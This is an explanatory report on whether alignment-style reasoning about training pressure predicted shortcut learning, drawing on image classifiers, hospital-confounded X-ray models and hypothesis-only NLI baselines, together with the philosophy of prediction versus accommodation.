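# Did reasoning about optimisation pressure predict shortcut learning?

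## Shortcuts, selection by training, and what counts as a prediction

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to reach the right answers by using a feature of the data that their makers did not have in mind. An image classifier may rely on surface texture when its makers expected it to use shape, and a language model may judge whether one sentence follows from another by the words they share. Such models do well on ordinary tests but fail, often badly, when that feature is missing.

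Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, count these cases as a success for reasoning about optimisation pressure, which this report calls selection reasoning. They argue that training rewards a model for scoring well, so we should expect it to produce whatever behaviour scores well, even if nobody wanted it. Whether shortcut learning supports selection reasoning depends on what that reasoning implied before the results came in, and how definitely.

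### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into "cow" and "camel". To build one, an engineer collects correctly labelled photographs and sets up a neural network, which is a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start at random values. The network takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a single number, positive for "cow" and negative for "camel".

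A loss function scores that output against the label. For two categories the usual choice is log-loss. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let f(x) be the network's output for photograph x. The loss is log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))). The product y·f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the network is right. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and less than 0.01 at a margin of 5. A fairly confident mistake, with a margin of −2, has a loss of 2.13. The loss keeps shrinking as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

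Gradient descent adjusts the parameters by using calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each one would lower the average loss. It moves each parameter slightly in that direction and repeats the step many thousands of times. Nothing in this procedure refers to cows. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, an overview that much later work starts from, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) attribute what a network learns to its architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser. Together these determine the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

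A large network can memorise its examples, so engineers hold back a random share of the photographs and measure accuracy on those. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). It can expose memorisation, but not a rule that depends on a regularity running through the whole collection, because a random split puts the same regularity on both sides. If nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass, nearly every cow in the test set does too, and a network that detects grass will pass. To find out which property of the photographs the network uses, engineers need an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data, such as photographs of cows on a beach.

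### What makes a rule a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder tests, such as real-world use. They distinguish shortcuts from other rules by the tests each one passes. Overfitted rules get the training examples right but fail on the i.i.d. test set, because they rely on peculiarities of those particular examples. Shortcuts pass both, as does the intended solution, but only the intended solution keeps working when the data change.

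Geirhos and colleagues ran a toy experiment with images of stars and moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to sort these images: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. A small network in which every unit connects to every pixel learned to use position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once the researchers controlled for position. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the right feature to use. The researchers point out that a convolutional network, which scans the whole image with the same small filters, could not have taken this shortcut, so the outcome depended on the architecture as well as the data.

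People decide what counts as intended. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with pictures of landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is irrelevant when the task is to recognise the bird, but if the task were to classify by habitat, the water would matter and the bird would be the distraction. Researchers also define shortcuts differently. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found three overlapping but different definitions in use: features that stop working when the data shift, features with no causal connection to the label, and features that tiny deliberate changes to the input can upset. This report defines a shortcut, much as Geirhos and colleagues do, as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when someone removes or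 reverses an incidental regularity in them. A cue is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label, and the intended cue is the one the designers wanted it to use.

### Three versions of selection reasoning

People who argue that selection by training leads to shortcuts make different assumptions. The weakest, the bare selection claim, is that training keeps whatever lowers the loss on the training data, whether or not the designers intended it.

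In a hypothetical set of 1,000 training photographs of cows and camels, the animal's shape always gives the right label. The background, grass for cows and sand for camels, gives the right label in 950; the other 50 show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. A network that uses only the background gets those 50 wrong, so its loss is higher than that of a network that uses shape. The bare claim therefore implies that networks will learn shape, which makes it hard to cite as the reason they pick up backgrounds.

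If the 50 exceptions are replaced with ordinary photographs, the background indicates the correct label in all 1,000. Both cues can then bring the loss equally low, so nobody could predict from the bare claim alone whether the network would learn the background or the animal. The claim does remove a reason for confidence, since good scores no longer show that the network has learned about animals.

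Predicting "background" requires a further assumption, usually that training favours whichever of the workable cues is easiest to learn. The easy-cue claim is the bare claim plus this assumption. Geirhos and colleagues state a strong form of it, that deep neural networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". In the same sentence, they concede that knowing which solutions are easy requires disentangling the architecture, the data, the loss and the optimiser. If the only way to discover which cue was easy is to see which one the network learned, the claim cannot turn out wrong, and nobody can use it to predict what a network will learn.

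One way out is to fix how easy a cue is before training. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, which is 0.95 for the background in the original photographs and 1 for shape. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. They built artificial data in which they set both in advance, for instance by amplifying one cue relative to the other, so the results could have gone against them. The models did come to rely on a sufficiently available cue over a more predictive one. The easy-cue claim, as people usually put it, doesn't specify how much ease makes up for a given loss of reliability. Without that, we can't tell whether the background in the cow and camel photographs, which is right in 950 cases, "would serve".

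It is also unclear how to measure how easy a cue is outside synthetic data. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, found no consensus on what makes a cue simple. Researchers have proposed the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the categories, the number of parameters a model needs, how well one can read the cue off an untrained network, and the length of the shortest description. Paren expects these measures to mostly agree in practice. Speed of learning is another candidate, but *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports an experiment in which it missed a cue that the network learned later than another.

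How easy a cue is to learn also depends on the learner. Paren trained plain layered networks and Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, on puzzles in which the label depends on whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The Transformers coped better with unreliable cues but struggled with complicated ones, while the plain networks showed the opposite pattern. The two also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole gap. Someone who had studied only the dataset could not have predicted which cue would be easy.

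The most informative version is a dynamics account. Instead of calling a feature "easy", it derives what the network learns from the equations of training, for a given architecture, loss and dataset. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, worked one out for telling cows from camels, where the intended cue is the animal's shape and the unintended one is the background. They noted that existing explanations covered two cases. In the first, neither cue is perfect, so the most accurate classifier has to use both. In the second, both are perfect but the background is simpler. Neither explanation covers the case where shape is a perfect and simple cue and the background is imperfect, yet models rely on the background there too.

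Their explanation depends on a rule that combines the two cues. A network can use the background for most of the photographs and handle the 50 exceptions separately. This rule also gets every training photograph right, so the bare claim does not exclude it. A linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, shows why training might arrive at this rule. When such a classifier can separate the two categories perfectly, gradient descent on log-loss moves towards the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to separate images by the intended cue grow with the number of images, so separating 1,000 animals by shape takes larger weights than separating 50. Putting some weight on the background, which takes care of the 950, and only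 as much on shape as the 50 require keeps the weights smaller overall.

They also bound the reliance on the background. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the photographs. With the background coded as +1 or −1, and under several simplifying conditions, the weight on the background lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. If r is 0.04, the background gets a weight of at least 0.6, out of a margin of about 1. As r approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero, so the reliance disappears.

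A second mechanism depends on training time. Early in training, the loss is about the same on every photograph, so the first updates change the background weight in proportion to the share of photographs where the background agrees with the label minus the share where it disagrees. In the example, that is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, nearly as large as the corresponding value of 1 for shape. Later updates reduce the model's reliance on the background, but it shrinks only in proportion to one over the logarithm of training time. Halving the reliance that remains after 1,000 units of training would take about a million units in total.

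Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a similar numerical example in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a perfect cue, a shortcut that was right about 90% of the time but ten times larger in scale, and 298 coordinates of random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but scored below 40%, worse than chance, on test data where the shortcut was wrong about 90% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. Puli and colleagues proved that the tendency towards the max-margin solution causes this, then designed loss functions that stop rewarding margins beyond a threshold. These losses reduced reliance on shortcuts in several vision and language tasks, which is decent evidence that the derivation identified a real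 cause.

Such derivations hold only under their assumptions, and small changes in the set-up can reverse the result. Hermann and colleagues proved, for their own artificial data, that linear networks have no bias towards the more available cue while networks with a common kind of nonlinear unit do. This seems to conflict with the failures of linear models in Puli and colleagues' experiment, probably because the inputs in Hermann and colleagues' data contain only the two cues, with no spare noise that a network could use to memorise exceptions. Li and colleagues assume that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the intended cue. They derive that computing each update from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while computing it from small batches favours the intended cue. Neither the bare claim nor the easy-cue claim implies anything about batch size.

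### Prediction and accommodation

Anyone can fit any of these versions to a finding after the fact. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that they set out to explain failures others had already reported. Philosophers of science have long argued about how much it should matter that an explanation came after the finding.

*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines the terms as they are now used. A hypothesis accommodates data if it fits them and its author designed it to fit them. It predicts data if it fits them without such design. In an older usage, a prediction had to come before the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this change. Imre Lakatos held that a research programme, a core theory surrounded by adjustable extra assumptions, makes progress only if its successive revisions predict facts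 nobody expected. But on that view, a theory's merit depends on when somebody happened to learn a fact. Elie Zahar proposed instead that a fact is novel if it was not part of the problem the theorist set out to solve. Astronomers had long known about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit when Einstein derived it, but it counted as novel because he had not used it in building his theory.

John Worrall took this further by asking how scientists used the data to construct the theory. A core theory usually leaves some quantities open. For example, the wave theory of light does not fix the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist can calculate it from an interference pattern. The pattern then supports the completed theory only if something else supports the idea that light is a wave.

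The claim that networks learn whichever cue is easiest doesn't specify which cue that is. If someone learns that image classifiers rely on texture and concludes from this that texture must have been the easiest cue, the finding doesn't support the claim. It would have counted fully as evidence if they had already established that texture was easier, using a measure that didn't depend on which cue the classifiers learned.

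Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify a different danger, overfitting. Real data contain noise, and a theorist who has seen all the data may build a theory that fits the noise. They imagine Annie, who sees a whole dataset before proposing her theory, and Penny, who sees part of it and predicts the rest. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit. Whether a theory came before or after the data is informative only when one cannot inspect both theories and score them for fit, with a penalty for each adjustable quantity. On this view, accommodation (building a theory to fit known data) is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting. The same reasoning supports holding back a share of the cow photographs, and *What is overfitting* (2021) connects the machine-learning notion to this philosophical debate.

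Others deny that timing matters. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some independent ground behind it, and that this ground is what supports the hypothesis. A lucky guess gets no extra support from having been made early. Colin Howson gave the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws many tickets, notes the share that are black, and proposes that the urn's proportion is about the same. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though it was drawn directly from them. Worrall also rejects time order as such, and defends the point again in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*. Dellsén even finds an advantage in accommodation, because nobody can have fabricated the data to suit a hypothesis that did not yet exist.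 Shortcuts found by researchers who had never heard of selection reasoning have the same advantage as evidence.

Most parties to this disagreement can accept that an advance statement is a useful sign that nobody adjusted the hypothesis to the result, even if the date has no value in itself. This sign is worth having for selection reasoning, because people mostly state such reasoning in words, with no count of adjustable quantities, and it is hard to tell by inspection how much they fitted to the result. Keynes's point still applies, though, so an early statement deserves more credit if it came with grounds. In this report, an advance prediction means an expectation that someone stated before anyone knew the result and that the result could have contradicted. On Zahar's principle, a hypothesis also deserves credit for implying a known fact that nobody used to construct it, but in informal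 argument it is often impossible to check whether the writer used the fact.

### Degrees of specificity

A prediction that hardly any result could contradict deserves little credit, however early it was made. The easiest prediction about a classifier is that some shortcut will appear. This almost follows from the formal definition that Li and colleagues adopt, under which there is a shortcut relative to an intended cue whenever that cue exists and the model gets some but not all cases right.

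Predicting which shortcut a network will learn is riskier than predicting that it will learn one. Photographs of cows and camels differ in the grass and sand, but perhaps also in the colour of the sky, the height of the camera or a photographer's watermark, and someone who names the grass and sand will be wrong if the network uses one of the others instead. Predicting how strongly the network will depend on the shortcut is a further step. A classifier that loses two percentage points of accuracy when cows appear on sand uses the background, but it is not much of a worry compared with one that calls every such cow a camel.

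Predicting the effect of a change in the data need not be harder than the other kinds of prediction. One could rightly expect that adding more camels on grass will weaken a network's reliance on background without knowing how strong that reliance was. But the versions of selection reasoning differ most clearly here, as an experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows. They took images with a perfect intended cue and added an artificial cue that agreed with the label in exactly half of them. Then they duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one, without adding any new pictures. The intended cue was still perfect, so the bare claim gives no reason to expect a change. The easy-cue claim gives no definite answer unless it specifies how ease trades off against reliability. On the dynamics account, early updates now push the network towards the artificial cue, so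 reliance on it should rise. Reliance did rise in the networks they trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs of objects.

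## X-ray models that recognised the hospital

People in machine learning told a story about a shortcut long before the best-documented cases. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network that can spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers train one on photographs of woods with and without tanks. It correctly sorts photographs held back from training but fails on a new set. Someone then notices that the photographer took the tank pictures on sunny days and the others on cloudy days, so the network has only learned to recognise the weather.

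The writer Gwern Branwen searched for the original story and collected dozens of versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which differ in nearly every detail. In some, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood ones. The cue may be clouds, the angle of the shadows, or the way a laboratory developed the film. One person remembered hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. When a version cites a source, it is a fairly recent retelling that leads to nothing earlier. Branwen concludes that the incident probably never happened.

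Many later versions of the story go back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of AI, who called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year tells it in nearly the same words but without that warning, as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks*. The brothers used it to argue that many rules fit the same examples, and that a network will learn the one that seems natural to us only if it resembles a human brain in its architecture, initial connections and even its socialisation. In the terms used here, that is an argument about inductive bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, retold the story in 2008 to illustrate a basic problem with learning from labelled examples, and said he had never found an original source. In his version, the tanks were photographed on cloudy days. Alexander Harrowell's retelling from September 2017 is the closest to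 selection reasoning. He wrote that a network will home in, "with the ferocious clarity of Darwinism", on any property that strongly predicts the training criterion.

Branwen traced the story as far back as a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks. He had stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone checked this. Branwen suspects that the speakers were Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who in 1964 published work on finding tanks in aerial photographs. If Branwen has the right talk, the system may have been unable to do what Fredkin suggested, because their group's preprocessing included a step that removes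 absolute brightness.

Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language, is an older precedent for such stories, and in his case someone ran the test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could no longer answer when he couldn't see them.

The tank story is a very unspecific prediction. People who repeated it plainly expected networks to learn some artefact of how the data were collected, but nobody expected the next network to learn the weather. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher whom Branwen quotes, made the same kind of mistake even though he knew the story. His students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed differently on different days, and the classifier learned to identify the classes by their bubbles. He discovered this from a saliency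 map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect the output. He advised randomising "even if you don't know what you are controlling for", which is probably the most anyone can learn from the story.

Informed people could dispute even that general expectation. Branwen guessed that modern image networks would be much less likely to rely on brightness, because engineers first train them on large, varied collections of images and deliberately vary the lighting. Branwen also doubted that biased datasets were a particularly serious or common problem in practice.

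### Telling datasets apart

A network can exploit a picture's origin only if the picture contains traces of it. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, tested for such traces in twelve collections that vision researchers used at the time. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each collection to identify which one a new image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from differences in subject, since some collections had more city streets and others more countryside. But when they cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier could still tell five collections apart 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One collection had more side views, and another had more racing cars.

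These differences also affected ordinary recognition. Systems that classified images as containing a car or not had an average precision (a score for ranking the right images first) of 53.4 on the collection they were trained on and 27.5 on the others.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three much larger collections of images from the internet, which they expected to be harder to tell apart. A modern network correctly identified which collection an image came from 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task. Liu and He also asked for forecasts, which is rare in this field. Before they knew the result, nine of the fourteen participants with experience in computer vision estimated how well a network would do. Two said 60%, six said 80% and one said 90%. These forecasts were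 good, and better than Liu and He's surprise at their own finding would suggest.

Nobody asked the forecasters which cue the network would use, and this was hard to determine even afterwards. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and distorted the colours. Accuracy mostly stayed above 75%, so they inferred that the network relied on more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, noticed that the collections differ in original image size, and that shrinking every image to a standard size leaves traces of its original size. They generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in one of the collections, and gave them to networks trained on the real images. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of the textures to that collection. When the researchers added a second resizing step to blur these traces, accuracy fell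 from about 85% to about 70%.

I think Saleknia and Sabokrou go too far in concluding that the collections barely differ in content. They clustered the images by features meant to capture content, and the clusters matched the collections only 47% of the time. But a simple classifier trained on the same features identified the collection 67% of the time.

Some traces of size may survive in those features too, so the balance between content and artefact remains unsettled.

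### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Even when a picture's source can be identified, a network trained for another task will use it only if it helps predict the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a case where the source did predict the label, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers put this down to sicker patients at Mount Sinai and to labelling software that counted pneumonia even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

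They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained at NIH scored 0.750 on new X-rays from NIH and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai scored 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where it was trained. A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 in Indiana.

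The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, because the pooled test also compares X-rays across hospitals. Going by the overall rates, in about 73% of the pairs the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets all of those pairs right, gets about 2% wrong and ties on the rest, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, which ignores the lungs, and it scored 0.861.

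The pooled network could still detect pneumonia. Within each hospital it did about as well as a network trained there alone, and in Indiana it scored highest of the three networks, although all the scores there are rough because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. The evidence that the hospital cue inflated the pooled score is much stronger than the evidence that it made the diagnosis worse.

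The researchers then tested whether a network could identify the hospital from the X-ray. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the image as NIH's. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

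Someone who took the tank story seriously would have expected an artefact here, but would have had no reason to guess that it would be the hospital. At least one person, Dan Piponi, already knew that a model could use the hospital, because he had seen it happen. Branwen quotes his remark from October 2017 that a diagnostic network at his work had used annotations on X-rays to identify the hospital, since hospitals specialise in different injuries. Zech and colleagues posted their preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), nine months later.

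Zech and colleagues then varied how common pneumonia was at each site. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
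| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This experiment tests a more specific claim than the tank story does. Zech and colleagues named the cue and hypothesised that the networks would rely on it more as the rates moved apart, and the results could have turned out otherwise. It is a less clear case of advance prediction, because they had no written analysis plan beforehand and may well have had the suspicious pooled score in mind when they framed the hypothesis.

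The bare selection claim works better here than it did with the cows and camels, where shape was a perfect cue, because X-ray signs of pneumonia are ambiguous and the hospital adds information. Log-loss is lowest on average when the network's output equals the true log-odds of disease (the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease). By Bayes' rule, these equal the log-odds of disease at that hospital plus a term for how strongly the image itself points to pneumonia. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, the ideal output for a Mount Sinai X-ray is 2.3 higher than for an equivalent NIH one when the rates are 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH, 4.7 higher when they are 9.9% and 0.1%, and the same when they are equal.

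So the bare claim, together with the fact that networks can identify the hospital from the image, implies the direction of the result and even a size for the effect, without any assumption about which cue is easier. The researchers did not compare the outputs with these numbers. But the same calculation applies to an ordinary regression with a variable for the hospital, and any medical statistician would have recognised the problem as confounding, so I would not count it as a distinctive success for reasoning about how neural networks are trained.

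The Indiana scores are harder to interpret. Adding the same amount to the prediction for every X-ray from one hospital cannot change the ranking within that hospital, so a simple adjustment for the site would not have lowered the Indiana scores. The lower scores suggest that the unbalanced networks also learned less about pneumonia, or that they treated some Indiana X-rays as if they came from Mount Sinai and others as if they came from NIH. With 39 cases, the differences may also be partly chance.

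### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often taking all the positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another, so the source perfectly predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and other online images, and the negative ones came from NIH. On X-rays from hospitals in Valencia, Spain, the detector lost half of its predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem. The original detector still had it when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so mismatched labels are less likely to have caused the drop.

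They also edited images to see what the detector was using. When they swapped the left-right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.6 for the positive image and rose by 13.9 for the negative one, far more than after swaps of random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.6.

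DeGrave and colleagues expected a dataset from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts, so they trained a second detector on X-rays from Valencia, where the same research team had published both the positive and the negative images. They report that this expectation was wrong. The second detector also did well on new X-rays from the same dataset and poorly on outside ones, apparently because the positive images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital, in different years. The researchers recommend publishing more detail about how X-rays were collected, so that medical experts can predict the likely shortcuts. Someone who knew only how training works could not have predicted that the markers or the shoulders would be shortcuts.

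The pneumonia study made better-informed forecasts possible. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) argues from it that networks trained on public collections of COVID-19 CT scans should generalise as badly or worse, because those scans vary in quality and come from many sources. This forecast is more specific than the tank story and comes with reasons. But some direct evidence was already available, since the same paper cites a CT model whose accuracy had dropped from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset.

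Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a detector that relied on either might keep scoring well there. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. It can also be unclear whether a cue is a shortcut. A 2019 study that Branwen discusses found that purple ink on the skin made a commercial network more likely to classify a mole as malignant. Doctors use the ink to mark suspicious moles, so it may be useful information in a clinic.

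Later work suggests that the risk of shortcuts depends a lot on who assembled the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each check a dataset for one particular shortcut. In these checks, image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the networks weren't built to detect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models, and says that adding more data does not necessarily help.

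## Language models that answered without reading the premise

In the best-known language datasets of the 2010s, the cues came from the people who wrote the sentences, rather than from scanners, metal tokens and differences between hospitals, as in the X-ray collections.

These datasets are for natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (guarantees that it is true), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The task appealed to researchers because doing it well seemed to require understanding both sentences.

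Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs of premises and hypotheses. Some 2,500 online workers saw captions of photographs, the premises, without the photographs. For each caption they wrote three new ones, the hypotheses: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected hypotheses in much the same way for MultiNLI (MNLI), which has 433,000 pairs. Its premises come from ten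 kinds of text, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls.

A worker who needs a false caption can save effort by using a negation or by saying that the person in the photograph is asleep. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) call the traces of such habits annotation artefacts. In SNLI, words like "nobody" and "no" were strong signs of a contradiction. So was "cat", probably because many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses used general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and neutral ones often added a purpose or a cause. Length was another clue, since the median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example in the instructions encouraged some of these habits, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and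 a purpose clause.

### Three tests without the premise

Three studies in 2018 trained classifiers on the hypothesis alone. This kind of test, called a partial-input baseline, measures how well a model can do without information the task is supposed to require. The usual comparison is the majority-class baseline, the score for always giving the most common label. In SNLI, that score is about 34%, because workers wrote one sentence for each of the three labels.

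Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network designed for NLI but removed the premise from its input. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, used a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word occurs under each label and combines the counts. Tsuchiya also tested SICK, an older dataset made by applying fixed rules to existing sentences.

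| Study | Dataset | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gururangan and colleagues | SNLI | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Tsuchiya | SNLI | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | MNLI, kinds of text seen in training | 53.9% | 35.4% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | MNLI, other kinds of text | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| Poliak and colleagues | MNLI, kinds of text seen in training | 55.5% | 35.5% |
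| Poliak and colleagues | MNLI, other kinds of text | 55.2% | 35.2% |
| Tsuchiya | SICK | 56.7% | 56.7% |

In an invented example, the premise is "A woman is tuning a piano" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is near the piano", which contradicts it. In Poliak and colleagues' counts for SNLI, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, so a classifier can label this pair correctly from that word alone. If the premise becomes "The piano stands in a locked, empty hall", the hypothesis follows from it, but the classifier still labels the pair a contradiction.

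Most cues are weaker than that. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. Because the labels are about equally common, this word alone makes a contradiction at least seven times as likely as either of the other labels. Gururangan and colleagues note that even the most predictive words are rare, so the classifiers must have used many different cues.

Poliak and colleagues tested a network that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The cues it used varied by dataset. In one, a program had made false hypotheses by swapping in unsuitable words, and the network had apparently learned to recognise bad grammar. On another, it scored 86.6%, above the best published system's 80.6%, partly by using ordinary knowledge. For example, it could label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false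 without seeing what either had been doing.

The hypothesis-only model's failure on a dataset about pronouns is more informative. Each hypothesis in that dataset repeats the premise with the pronoun replaced by a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". Poliak and colleagues remark that this would seem to favour a hypothesis-only model as much as possible, since the hypothesis contains everything in the premise. But the model scored 49.95%, exactly what it would get by always guessing the most common label. The network could not learn to use this information from a few thousand training pairs, though it could easily pick up a word like "Nobody". This fits the easy-cue claim, but the explanation was made after the result was known.

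### Whether models with both sentences use the cue

A high score on the hypothesis alone shows that the data contain a cue, but not that a model given both sentences relies on it. Tsuchiya's classifier scored 63.3% on SNLI using naive Bayes, which only counts words and involves no gradient descent, so this result doesn't yet show what training does to a neural network.

The bare selection claim implies that the networks of 2018 would use the cue at least somewhat. As with the X-rays, the cue added information, because the networks could not always work out how the two sentences relate.

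To check this, Gururangan et al. and Tsuchiya each split the SNLI test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best network that Gururangan et al. tested, given both sentences, scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The weaker of Tsuchiya's two networks scored 87.8% and 57.8%. One would expect these drops if the networks relied on the cue, which points to the wrong label in the hard pairs. But the hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons, since many easy pairs contain simple, legitimate inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". And 72.7% is far above chance, so the networks were clearly using the premise as well.

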